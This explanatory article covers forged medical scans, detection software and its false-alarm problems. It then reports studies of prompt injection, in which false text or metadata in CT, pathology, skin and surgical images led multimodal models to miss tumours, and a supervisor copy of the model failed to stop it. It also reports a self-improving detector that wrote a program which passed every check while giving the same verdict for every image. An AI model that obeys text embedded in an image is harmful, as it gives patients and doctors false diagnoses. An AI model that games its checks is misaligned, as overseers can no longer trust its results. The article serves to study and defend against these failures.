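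Removing lesions also has a legitimate use. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a review published in July, describes software that replaces a tumour in an MRI scan with healthy-looking tissue to prepare the scan for other programs. Most of the tools it reviewed handle one organ or one kind of lesion, and only one covers several organs. General-purpose image models do not have that restriction.

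An edited scan is harmless in a training set that labels it as edited, but dangerous if it reaches a patient's record without the label. A hospital therefore can't treat artificial tissue as proof of an attack. Researchers may also have bad motives, since Mirsky and colleagues list falsified research among the reasons for altering scans. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, an October 2026 study, 24 expert reviewers tried to distinguish AI-made forgeries from authentic research images and were right 50.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The images were laboratory protein tests and photographs of tumours, not patients' scans.

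### Confirmed cases

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone using a generative model to alter a patient's scan and mislead the treating doctor. The confirmed frauds with medical images were attempts to get money from insurers, and most used genuine X-rays with false descriptions.

The closest case to real tampering involves dental X-rays. In *Gardner v. Schumacher*, a federal judge in New Mexico refused in January 2021 to halt the revocation of a dentist's licence. Dentistry Today reports that the ruling cites a fraud complaint about two X-rays of one tooth that the dentist had sent to the insurer Delta Dental. The second appeared to be a copy of the first with decay added. Both showed the tooth from exactly the same angle, and the second still showed the outline of the first's cut corners. The article says that the court affirmed the evidence of manipulation, but the passage it quotes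 describes the complaint's allegations. The article does not describe a criminal conviction over the image or suggest that a generative model was used.

A fraud conviction in Ohio involved cruder methods. Thomas O'Lear, who ran a company that took X-rays in nursing homes, received a 15-year sentence in September 2022 for billing public health insurance for thousands of services the company had not provided, including about 151 X-rays dated after the patients' deaths. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, in *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2022), O'Lear falsified X-ray images during an audit by presenting the same real image repeatedly, sometimes as X-rays of different patients.

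In March 2022 a jury convicted a Wisconsin dentist, Scott Charmoli, who drilled away parts of patients' teeth, X-rayed the damage and sent the pictures to insurers as if they showed the teeth before treatment. Pearl, a company that sells software for checking dental claims, told Dentistry Today about a provider who had used one X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients. Pearl's software found reused pictures but could not detect altered ones.

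Insurers may be easier to mislead than doctors, because they see a copy of the image and never meet the patient. Dentistry Today describes a 1999 experiment in which researchers added decay, fractures and other damage to dental X-rays and sent them to insurance companies, which authorised treatment in every case. In a later test, dentists identified the altered X-ray only 56 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could now alter their own normal X-ray to show plausible evidence of illness for an insurance or disability claim.

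Attacks on a patient's diagnosis may well be rare, since a forger who wants money has easier ways to get it. They would also be harder to discover than the known frauds, which left obvious signs such as a duplicated picture, a dead patient or an impossible camera angle. A well-made edit to one scan would leave none of these, and a doctor who later found a missed tumour would probably blame human error.

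Dentistry Today advises insurers and courts to get the image from the original database, because exported copies lose the database's protection. This advice works when an outsider has altered a copy, but not when the person under suspicion runs the database.

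## Telling real scans from fake ones

An insurer or hospital that doubts an image can ask a radiologist to judge it or run detection software on it. Most published tests of either method use about as many fake images as genuine ones, but almost every scan in a hospital archive is genuine.

### Seventeen radiologists

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, March 2026), Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues tested 17 radiologists with up to 40 years of experience. The radiologists came from 12 centres in six countries and judged 264 X-rays in two sets, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). According to Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, which reprints the study's abstract, the first set had 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, half of them made with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the second had 110 chest X-rays,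 half of them made with RoentGen, a chest X-ray model built by Stanford researchers. The fakes were entirely artificial images, not edited scans of real patients.

At first the radiologists did not know what the study was about. After they had rated the quality of the first set of images and given diagnoses, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41 per cent) said that some of the images were AI-generated.

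The 41 per cent figure is a share of radiologists, but some news reports treated it as a share of images. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots*, for example, says the radiologists identified fakes "only 41% of the time". A radiologist who became suspicious of a single image would count among the seven radiologists in that figure, so it can't show how many fakes anyone caught. Blum's *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026) reports the figure correctly and adds that 76 per cent of the participants had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

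The researchers then explained the study's purpose and asked the radiologists whether each image was real or fake. Mean accuracy was 75 per cent on the GPT-4o set, where guessing would have given 50, and individual radiologists scored between 58 and 92 per cent. On the RoentGen set the mean was 70 per cent. RSNA's press release gives 62 to 78 per cent as the range of individual scores on that set, but the abstract gives the same figures as the confidence interval around the mean, so the range in the press release may be an error.

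Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake radiologists make. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that the experts missed one in five AI-generated X-rays. If that applies to the GPT-4o set, the radiologists must have called about 30 per cent of the genuine X-rays fake to end up at 75 per cent overall. The four radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study were much less likely to call an X-ray fake. They identified 56 per cent of wholly artificial X-rays and wrongly suspected under 8 per cent of real ones, which would come to about 74 per cent accuracy on an even mix of images. The two groups were about equally good at telling the images apart, but the first would wrongly suspect roughly four times as many patients with genuine X-rays.

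Experience made no measurable difference in Tordjman and colleagues' study, although specialists in bones and joints did better than the others.

The radiologists' most common clue was bone that looked too smooth, with an outer layer of uniform thickness, which they noted in 47 per cent of cases. They noted overly even grain in 35 per cent and slightly unnatural soft tissue in 30 per cent. RSNA's list also includes very straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that often cross only one side of the bone. These signs are specific to particular models, and Tordjman and colleagues concede that later versions may not produce them. The signs are also little help with scans like those in CT-GAN, where everything outside one small block is genuine.

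JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate on both real and fake images.

The researchers gave the same task to four multimodal models. On the first set, GPT-4o scored 85 per cent, GPT-5 83 per cent, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 59 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 per cent. GPT-4o had generated the fakes in that set, which may have helped it. On the RoentGen images, its score fell to 75.5 per cent.

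In a separate test by Cronshaw and Williams, radiologists recognized about three in four images from an adapted version of the image generator Stable Diffusion as AI-generated, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. In an editorial accompanying Tordjman and colleagues' study, Bhayana and Krishna concluded that visual inspection alone may no longer be enough, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*

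### What detection software looks for

Detectors learn from thousands of images that their developers have labelled real or fake. Most of the evidence they pick up is invisible to people.

Noise can help distinguish real scans from fake ones. The grain in a CT or X-ray image comes from the limited number of X-rays that reach the detector and from the way the scanner's software processes them, so neighbouring pixels vary together in a characteristic way. A generative model can copy the anatomy well but the grain badly. Detection software may subtract each pixel from its neighbours, which removes most of the ribs and organs and leaves the fine differences where the grain is visible.

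Frequency can also help tell real scans from fake ones. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, gradual changes in brightness to very fine detail. In a genuine CT slice, the strength of these patterns falls off smoothly as the detail gets finer. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, averaged the patterns of many slices and found that the averages for artificial slices had streaks along the horizontal and vertical axes and uneven amounts of fine detail. This is probably partly because many generators build a small image first and then enlarge it, which leaves regular traces.

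Some detectors start from a vision-language model instead. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions, turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so a program can check whether an X-ray is closer to the phrase "a real medical image" or to "a fake medical image". CLIP is good at recognising what a picture shows but weak on fine detail. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) therefore added layers that learn noise and texture, and let the program use a few labelled examples when classifying an image. These additions raised accuracy from 70.9 to 91.6 per cent.

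MedForge-Reasoner, the detector that Chen and colleagues trained on their MedForge images, explains its verdicts. It first draws a box around a suspicious area, then describes what is wrong there, and finally gives a verdict. The explanation gives a doctor something to check, but it doesn't improve the verdict. The detector scored 99.2 per cent with explanations, while a version that answered only real or fake scored 99.4. The boxes are also rough, overlapping the altered area by an average of 32 per cent, where 100 is a perfect match.

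### Why tools for photographs do badly on CT

Most research on fake images concerns photographs and faces. Detectors for photographs learn how colours and textures normally go together across three colour channels, but a CT slice has one channel, and a forgery may show only as slight errors in tissue density. Errors in content, such as a misplaced shadow, can also reveal a fake face or street scene, but they have no obvious counterpart in a lung.

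Li and colleagues built MedForensics, a collection of 116,000 medical images, to test how well fakes can be detected. Half the images are artificial, made by 12 generators, and the collection covers six kinds of imaging: ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides, MRI, CT and X-ray. They retrained seven existing detectors on it and compared them with their own, DSKI. On CT, DSKI scored 92.7 per cent, while UniFD, a tool for photographs, scored 54.6 and RECCE, a tool for faces, scored 51.4. DSKI did worst on X-rays, at 83.4 per cent. A radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist, each judging images from their own field, scored between 68.5 and 74.1 per cent.

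A harder test is to train a detector on images from one generator and then use it on images from others. Li and colleagues trained seven detectors on slices from one GAN and tested them on 29,990 slices, half of them real and half made by ten generators. The table gives the percentage of slices that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Generator used in training | Tumour edits by CT-GAN | Tumour edits by Stable Diffusion | Slices made from text by GenerateCT | Mean of all ten |
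|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a general image network | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 62 |
| SAFE | 100 | 54 | 59 | 50 | 64 |
| UFD | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| NPR | 100 | 73 | 78 | 50 | 73 |
| FerretNet | 100 | 77 | 97 | 52 | 79 |
| FreqNet | 100 | 98 | 98 | 91 | 87 |
| The team's CT detector | 100 | 90 | 91 | 100 | 96 |

Every detector was nearly perfect on images from the generator it was trained on. Many of the accuracies near 50% in the other columns are exactly 50.00%, which in a balanced set almost certainly means that the detector gave every image the same label. Sometimes the detector's scores helped distinguish fake images from real ones, but the cut-off was wrong. NPR, for example, ranked the GenerateCT fakes as more suspicious than most of the genuine slices, but all its scores fell on the same side of the cut-off.

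FreqNet, a frequency-based method designed for photographs, is an exception. It beat the specialised CT detector on both sets of tumour edits, the images most like real tampering. This result may overstate how well it detects tampering, because all the genuine slices came from one public collection of scans, CT-RATE, while CT-GAN's edits start from another, LIDC-IDRI. A detector could score well by telling the collections apart without detecting the edits.

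In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check, because their genuine and altered scans all come from LIDC-IDRI. They used complete CT volumes in which one of four generators had added or removed a lung nodule, trained each detector on one generator's edits and tested it on the others'. FreqNet's area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that it finds a random altered scan more suspicious than a random genuine one, averaged 62.9, where 50 is guessing. It was between 56 and 67 when the edits came from CT-GAN. The earlier test differed in other ways, such as judging single slices rather than whole volumes, but a fall from 98 per cent accuracy to near guessing makes its result hard to trust.

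HexMIL, the detector built by Pontorno and colleagues, averaged 92.0, against 82.9 for the next best. It cuts each slice into small patches and learns which patches to give the most weight, and then which slices. This suits the problem because an altered nodule fills a tiny part of a scan, and a detector that weighs everything equally can lose it among the healthy tissue. The point HexMIL marked as most suspicious was inside the altered area in about 71 per cent of cases. So far they have tested it only on lung scans, not on other organs or MRI.

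Removed lesions are harder for some methods to detect than added ones. Pontorno and colleagues note that Back-in-Time Diffusion, which learns what normal scans look like and flags departures, works well on added tumours but struggles with removals because the patched area looks statistically like healthy tissue. In Mirsky and colleagues' study, radiologists who had been warned about tampering also struggled with removals.

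### New generators

A detector in a hospital would face images from models that did not exist when its developers trained it. Li and colleagues tested DSKI on 1,000 real retina images and 1,000 artificial ones from a model that was not among its 12 generators. It scored 86.6 per cent, and 88.7 per cent after the team added a few labelled examples from that model without retraining DSKI.

The edits in the MedForge collection come from ten different models. MedForge-Reasoner scored 99.2 per cent overall when trained on all ten, and 93.9 per cent when four were left out of training. That test still included edits by the other six. If the detector again scored 99 per cent on those six, it caught only about 88 per cent of the edits by the four new models.

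Chen and colleagues also tested the detector on four outside collections, where it scored between 90.7 and 99.6 per cent. Two of these contain only fakes, so the team added genuine chest X-rays from MIMIC, a public hospital database that had also supplied the genuine chest X-rays for training. The added images may therefore have resembled those the detector was trained on. The highest score came on a collection that two members of the team had built.

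### Genuine scans flagged as fake

Chen and Feng (2026) retested MedForge-Reasoner in September and reported much worse results in *MedForge-RSI*. In tests meant to resemble everyday use, the model still caught 99 per cent of the fakes, but it also labelled 40 per cent of the authentic images as forged. Overall accuracy fell to 59 per cent in a larger test on images the team had distorted, for example by resizing them, printing and rescanning them, or capturing them from a screen.

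The detector's reported accuracy falls from 79.5 per cent on the main test set to 77 per cent on images from unseen generators, but with only 200 images in each set the difference could be chance. Most of the errors in both sets were probably genuine images that the detector labelled as fake.

The two MedForge papers are hard to reconcile. Both draw test images from the same 30,000 that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training. In the first paper the detector accepted 99.2 per cent of the genuine images, and in the second it accepted 53.8 per cent of a sample of 1,000. These images were undistorted, so distortion can't explain the difference. Chen and Feng describe their protocol as closer to deployment but don't explain a gap that large. Outsiders have had results closer to the second figure, as the October study below found.

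One study let a detector improve itself while the underlying model stayed fixed. In each of 20 rounds, the detector judged 40 labelled images, reviewed its mistakes, and wrote notes and small image-analysis programs to use later. A change was kept only if it did not reduce accuracy, including on a separate set of 100 images. The best-supported version accepted 89.3 per cent of genuine images, up from 53.8, and caught 86.4 per cent of the fakes. It still rejected about 41 per cent of genuine images when they were distorted.

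The checks on the detector's proposed changes mattered more than how ingenious the changes were. When a mistake in the scoring code let every change through for a day, the same set-up finished 17.5 points lower than it did with working checks. But one program that the detector wrote passed every check even though it gave the same result for every image, that the angles of the ribs were "too dense, therefore fake". One configuration scored 87 per cent in its best run but averaged 79 over three. The procedure also needs a steady supply of images already confirmed as real or fake, which few hospitals have.

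In October, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, tested how well fake chest X-rays can be detected when they are submitted to a research collection. They trained a simple classifier on top of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using genuine X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and fakes from one generator, Cheff. They used 3,000 more NIH images to set a cut-off that would flag about 5 per cent of genuine X-rays.

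On new images from the same sources, the detector worked as designed, flagging 110 of 2,297 genuine X-rays and all 1,000 Cheff fakes. It also caught 4,677 of 5,000 fakes from SynthCheX, a collection made with a generator that had not been used to develop the detector. But when the team applied the same cut-off to 957 genuine X-rays from Indiana University, it flagged 568 (59.4 per cent). A version built on a model trained for medical images flagged 15.9 per cent, still three times the intended rate.

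Ordinary file compression had a similar effect. After the team saved the test images as JPEGs at a common quality setting, the detector flagged 82 per cent of the genuine X-rays as fake. A new cut-off for compressed images reduced false alarms to 6.5 per cent, but the detector then caught only 49 per cent of the SynthCheX fakes. Including processed images in the training raised the catch rate on SynthCheX by an average of 15 percentage points across 13 kinds of processing.

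Shahriyar and colleagues also tested MedForge-Reasoner, which misclassified 178 of 300 genuine NIH X-rays as fake and 127 of 300 Cheff images as real. The test on the Cheff images was a little unfair because the detector was trained to find edits and those images were wholly artificial, but this doesn't explain its errors on the genuine X-rays.

Adding a second check, on image quality, led to more genuine X-rays being rejected. Together, the two checks rejected 29 per cent of the genuine X-rays and still accepted 152 of the 5,000 SynthCheX fakes. When another AI model picked the best-looking fakes for submission, those fakes passed the quality check more often but were no more likely to pass both checks.

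### Ten altered scans among 100,000

Suppose an archive holds 100,000 scans, somebody has altered 10 of them, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both altered and genuine scans. It would flag 9 or 10 of the altered scans, along with 5 per cent of the genuine ones, or about 5,000. A radiologist who spent ten minutes on each flagged scan would need about 835 hours to check them all.

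The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, gives the chance that a flagged scan really is altered:

chance = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

If 1 in 10,000 scans has been altered, and a detector catches 95 per cent of altered scans but also flags 5 per cent of genuine ones, the chance that a flagged scan has been altered is about 0.19 per cent, or 1 in 527.

The figure of 10 in 100,000 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true share of fakes, and since no case has been confirmed, it may well be lower, which would make the alarms even less reliable. The 95 per cent is generous too. Shahriyar and colleagues' detector would have flagged some 59,000 genuine scans in an archive like Indiana University's, and the improved MedForge detector about 10,700 in an archive of undistorted images. Even the best result in Chen and colleagues' first paper, 89 false alarms among 10,000 genuine images,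 would mean about 890 per 100,000.

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 1 genuine scan in 10,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this standard, the hospital would have to run it on about 30,000 of its own genuine scans without a false alarm.

The same detector is far more useful when there is already reason to doubt a scan, such as a new nodule in an area that was clear last month or an entry in the archive's log showing that somebody replaced a file at night. In the table, the detector stays at 95 per cent and only the probability of tampering before the test changes.

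| Situation | Chance of tampering before the test | If the detector flags the scan | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check of every scan | 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 1 in 190,000 |
| Something looks odd | 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| Serious grounds for suspicion | 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |

In the last two rows, a flag is a good reason to get the scanner's own copy, compare the scan with an earlier one, or scan the patient again. In the first row, a pass adds little information because the scan was already almost certainly genuine.

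Screening a research collection is also realistic, because the fakes may be numerous and wrongly rejecting a genuine scan does less harm than it would in patient care. If 3,000 of 10,000 submitted X-rays were artificial, the detector would remove 2,850 of them and 350 of the 7,000 genuine ones, a loss researchers can usually accept. The curator would still have to set the cut-off using genuine images from each contributing hospital, and about 150 fakes would get in. Shahriyar and colleagues therefore want collections to ask for a checkable record of each examination as well, since even an artificial X-ray that looks right in every pixel doesn't come from a real patient.

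## Multimodal models that obey text inside an image

Detection software for fake scans looks for false tissue, so it could easily pass a scan whose only alteration is a few words typed into the black margin. A radiologist would wonder who had put the words there, but a multimodal model may change its diagnosis because of them.

Multimodal models can obey text inside an image because they receive the image and the doctor's question as one sequence of tokens, and only training makes them likely to treat that text as evidence rather than as instructions. A word processor, by contrast, keeps its commands separate from the text of a document, so it never acts on a sentence in it.

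*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 review, defines prompt injection as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. The text injected into a medical image may be a command about what to report or just a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis isn't strictly an instruction, and it works much like the misleading notes that Lee and colleagues placed beside chest X-rays, but security researchers use the term for both kinds of text.

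Radiologists routinely read text on scans. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of the clues that let models answer medical questions without interpreting the image, lists the usual kinds: the patient's position, the scanning protocol, the side of the body, measurements and the name of the device. A radiologist knows where each of these comes from and what it can show. The letter L marks the left side and gives no information about a tumour, and no step in a hospital's workflow produces a caption telling the reader what to conclude. A multimodal model, by contrast, receives the words without any reliable sign of who wrote them.

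Deleting all the text would create other problems, since a head CT without its L and R markers is easy to read the wrong way round. *MedQA-MM* recommends removing nonessential overlays, keeping those needed for safe interpretation, and documenting which ones stay.

### Hidden instructions and missed tumours

The first large test in medicine came from researchers in Dresden and Aachen. For *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The set included three images of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, endoscopic pictures of the digestive tract, microscope slides, and photographs of melanomas. The team asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short form, then repeated the request with added text that told the model to overlook the tumour.

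They put the text in the typed prompt, in the image, or in an earlier image in the same conversation. In some versions the letters in the image were so faint or so small that a person would probably miss them. A doctor judged whether each answer reported the tumour. Across 594 attacks on four models, the percentage of answers that missed it rose sharply:

| Model | Tumour missed, no added text | Tumour missed, added text |
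|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

The results in the first column are poor even on their own, given that the team chose tumours that looked highly suspicious. The second column combines the three routes, and one of them, the typed prompt, hardly tests the image, since a model is supposed to follow typed prompts. Text in an earlier image did less harm than the other two routes.

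Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58 per cent of tumours with bold lettering and 33 per cent with faint lettering, and Claude 3 Opus missed 69 and 14 per cent. Claude 3 Opus had a higher miss rate than 14 per cent with no added text, probably because the samples were small.

The added text raised the miss rate on every type of image, by 32 percentage points on ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 on MRI, 58 on CT and 61 on microscope slides. With three images of each type, only the gap between ultrasound and CT was statistically clear.

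Clusmann and colleagues then tried three defences: a reminder about ethical standards in the prompt, a second copy of the model acting as a supervisor, and both together. The supervisor received the first copy's answer, was instructed to search the image for malicious content, and could repeat the answer or replace it. None of the defences helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder cut the share of successful attacks from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

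The supervisor was a second copy of the same model looking at the same image, so its failure is not very surprising. Whatever made the first copy follow the text was likely to affect the second.

An attacker needs access only to the image or prompt before the model receives it, not to the model itself. Clusmann and colleagues mention discs from outside imaging practices and malicious browser extensions as possible routes. They consider the flaw fundamental to language models, because these models work by following their input.

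The tests ran between June and September 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models tested. The team could not include Gemini 1.5 because Google's safeguards stopped it from answering questions about radiology images.

### Pen marks and watermarks

Many images contain misleading text that nobody intended as an attack. Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer or to circle tissue for a genetic test. When a laboratory scans the slide, the handwriting becomes part of the picture.

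*A pen mark is all you need*, by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, begins by measuring how often pathology slides have pen marks. Among 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, 11.6 per cent had marks on average, ranging from 0.9 per cent of ovarian cancer slides to 32.8 per cent of prostate cancer slides. Five German pathology institutes each checked at least 100 of their own cases. About 18 per cent of their slides had marks, and two-thirds of those had readable text. The rate may be lower in the research collection because slides were cleaned or cropped before they went online.

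The team then gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o slides from 42 patients and asked them to stage a bowel cancer, count the lymph nodes that breast cancer had reached, and name the mutation in a thyroid cancer. Without labels, the models averaged 52, 31 and 64 per cent on these tasks. With a false handwritten label beside the tissue, all three models scored 0 per cent on every task, which is worse than random guessing. With a correct label, the Claude models scored 100 per cent and GPT-4o scored 84 per cent.

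A second experiment used a weaker clue. The team invented two hospitals, one specialising in ovarian cancer and one in prostate cancer, and put their logos on slides from 30 other patients. The models had to identify which of five organs the tumour came from. A logo gives some information about where a slide was made, but it is poor evidence about a particular piece of tissue.

| Model | No logo | Matching logo | Misleading logo |
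|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 30 | 90 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 90 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 100 | 0 |

*Percentage of answers that named the right organ.*

The team repeated both experiments with an extra instruction to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks, which brought the total to 3,888 observations. The instruction made no significant difference. With misleading text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 2.8 to 6.5 per cent and GPT-4o's stayed at 0. The models could also flag apparent conflicts between the text and the tissue, but false labels clearly increased flagging only in the thyroid task.

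The researchers wrote the false labels themselves, though not to simulate an attack, and they acknowledge that real pen marks are usually correct. The rate at which genuine handwriting would mislead a model is therefore unknown, and probably far lower than these scores suggest. Correct marks can also do harm. A developer who tests a model on marked slides may think it interpreted the tissue when it read the answer written on the slide, and a doctor who wants a second opinion gains nothing from a model that repeats the first one.

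All three models were general-purpose, and the researchers did not test any trained specifically on pathology. They expect such models to be less prone to the error, according to *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a statement from EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre that helped to run the study.

### When two checks share one picture

Developers increasingly build agents, in which a model works in steps and calls other programs. This seems to offer a safeguard, because software can compare the model's answer with the results from those programs and raise an alarm when they differ. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested that safeguard in October on an agent that decides whether a skin lesion is cancer.

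The agent produces two diagnoses. A lookup tool finds the five most similar photographs in a reference collection of 1,609 and returns the diagnosis that most of them share. A vision-language model then receives the photograph and the lookup results and gives its own diagnosis. The team tested the agent on 344 images from 206 patients, after marking each lesion with faint text that contradicted the true diagnosis.

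They tried two processing orders and changed nothing else. In the first, the software shrank the whole photograph to a small fixed size for the lookup, which made the added text too small to read. In the second, the software cropped the photograph to the lesion before shrinking it, so the text stayed legible and pulled the lookup towards photographs with the wrong diagnosis. Both answers were wrong and agreed with each other in 35 per cent of all cases with the whole photograph and in 55 per cent with the cropped lesion.

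Paul and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into five cases:

| Lookup | Model | What comparing the answers reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | They agree, so no alarm |
| Wrong | Right | They differ, so an alarm |
| Right | Wrong | They differ, so an alarm |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | They agree, so no alarm |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | Cannot happen when only two answers exist |

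Suppose the lesion is cancer. The only wrong answer is "not cancer", so if the lookup and the model both make a mistake, they must make the same one. To a program that sees only the two answers, this looks exactly like both being right. The share of faulty cases that a comparison can catch is therefore:

share caught = (only lookup wrong + only model wrong) ÷ (only lookup wrong + only model wrong + both wrong)

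In the cropped version, at least one answer was wrong for about 77 of every 100 images, and both were wrong for 55. Any method of comparing the two answers could therefore catch at most 22 of the faulty cases, or 29 per cent. With the whole photograph, at least one answer was wrong for about 81 images and both for 35, so comparison could catch at most 46, or 57 per cent. The agent made mistakes on about as many images either way, but comparison would miss far more of them in the cropped version.

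Ordinary testing would not have exposed the difference, because the two versions were almost equally accurate on unaltered photographs. The average of the scores on cancers and on other lesions was 76.6 per cent for the whole photograph and 77.2 per cent for the crop.

The agent also did worse on altered images, scoring 27.0 per cent with whole photographs and 24.7 with cropping, against 38.4 for the model alone. Blurring or compressing the photographs did much less damage. The meaning of the added text misled the lookup, since text of the same size and position but with no diagnostic meaning didn't pull it in any consistent direction.

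The model and the lookup agreed partly because the model was given the lookup's result. When the team withheld that result, both answers were wrong in 38 per cent of cases in the cropped version, down from 55 per cent. Most of the shared error remained because both still depended on the same altered photograph.

Cropping isn't always riskier. When the team put the text at the edge of the photograph, both answers were wrong in at most 9 per cent of cases, because cropping removed the text and shrinking made it unreadable. The order effect on lesions also appeared in 309 photographs from a hospital in Argentina, where the shared error rate was 49 per cent with cropping and 31 per cent without.

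Paul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an agent comparing specific diagnoses could catch some shared errors, because two wrong answers might then differ. They tested a program that looks for text in pictures, and it caught 83 per cent of the altered images while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the clean ones. The program would be harder to use on radiology images, because many of them contain legitimate text.

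The percentages come from two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-Med, which are well behind current models. They also reflect a worst case in which every image carried contradictory text. The argument about two answers does not depend on which model the agent uses.

### Whether newer models resist better

Tests have not shown that newer models are generally less susceptible, although one family of models did improve between generations. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 clips of surgical video and eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding or gauze, then added false text to the video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the text stayed on screen for the whole clip.

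| Model | Unaltered video | False text throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 65 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70 | 16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30 points and its predecessor lost 52 on the same clips, which makes this the fairest comparison available. The newer model also sometimes warned that a watermark did not fit the video. Still, a model that is wrong half the time is no use in an operating theatre. The text did not have to be conspicuous, as o4-mini detected bleeding in only half of the clips that showed it, whether the text was obvious or imitated a surgical device's display.

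The team also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. Working in steps helped Qwen2.5-VL but made o4-mini worse. The false text also led to errors in these assessments, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the text disrupts the model's perception of the video. That may be right, but a model's written steps don't necessarily show how it reached its answer. It could have taken its conclusion from the text and written steps to fit. Google, OpenAI and Qwen's developers have since released newer models.

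Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, ran the most direct test on models from 2026. In April they gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 magnified pictures of 52 biopsied skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. Each model chose between the two diagnoses three times for each picture. On unaltered pictures the models were right 58 to 62 per cent of the time. The team then added a single word naming the wrong diagnosis, in small letters in a corner of the picture, in the file's metadata, or in both. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 2 per cent for every model, wherever the word was placed.

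The metadata result is worrying for anyone who uploads pictures to a chatbot. Removing visible text would not have helped, because these services evidently pass some of a file's hidden fields to the model. Güler and colleagues tested the ordinary web versions of these services and did not determine which fields reach the model.

Little else in the answers would have alerted a user. The models also estimated details such as the lesion's size and place on the body, and their accuracy on these changed by less than two points on average. Their stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. When asked repeatedly about unaltered pictures, the models changed their answer at least once in 15 to 25 per cent of cases. With the false word present, they gave the same wrong answer almost every time, so a careful user who asked three times would have been reassured by the agreement.

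Güler and colleagues point out that these figures are an upper limit, because the attacker in their test always knew the true diagnosis. The task also made the models more likely to follow the text, since the images were so hard that the models did little better than chance on them, and the answer form gave them no way to report a conflict. A human reader who could barely tell the lesions apart might reasonably rely on a label too. But the models had no way to judge whether the label was trustworthy, and they didn't warn that it disagreed with the image.

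For the same reason, the result does not prove that models have become worse since 2024. Clusmann and colleagues mostly used commands and obvious tumours, while the 2026 test used false labels and ambiguous lesions. But the Claude family, which had been the most resistant in 2024, gave 1 correct answer out of 156 when the false word was in the metadata.

Results were similar for brain scans. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten commercial models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. When the images carried a visible false report, every model reported a tumour in every healthy brain. Text invisible to people had a smaller effect, but it still cut median accuracy from 69 to 43 per cent. Protective instructions raised accuracy to only 56 per cent, and three models still reported a tumour in every healthy brain.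 The abstract does not name the models, so it doesn't show whether the latest ones do better.

Marks without words seem to cause errors without leading models to a particular wrong answer. When Lee and colleagues drew an arrow on chest X-rays, GPT-5.5 named the right finding in 29 per cent of cases if the arrow pointed at it and in 14 per cent if it pointed elsewhere. Few of the new errors matched the wrong finding that the radiologist had chosen for the case, as with the other misleading pictures in their study.

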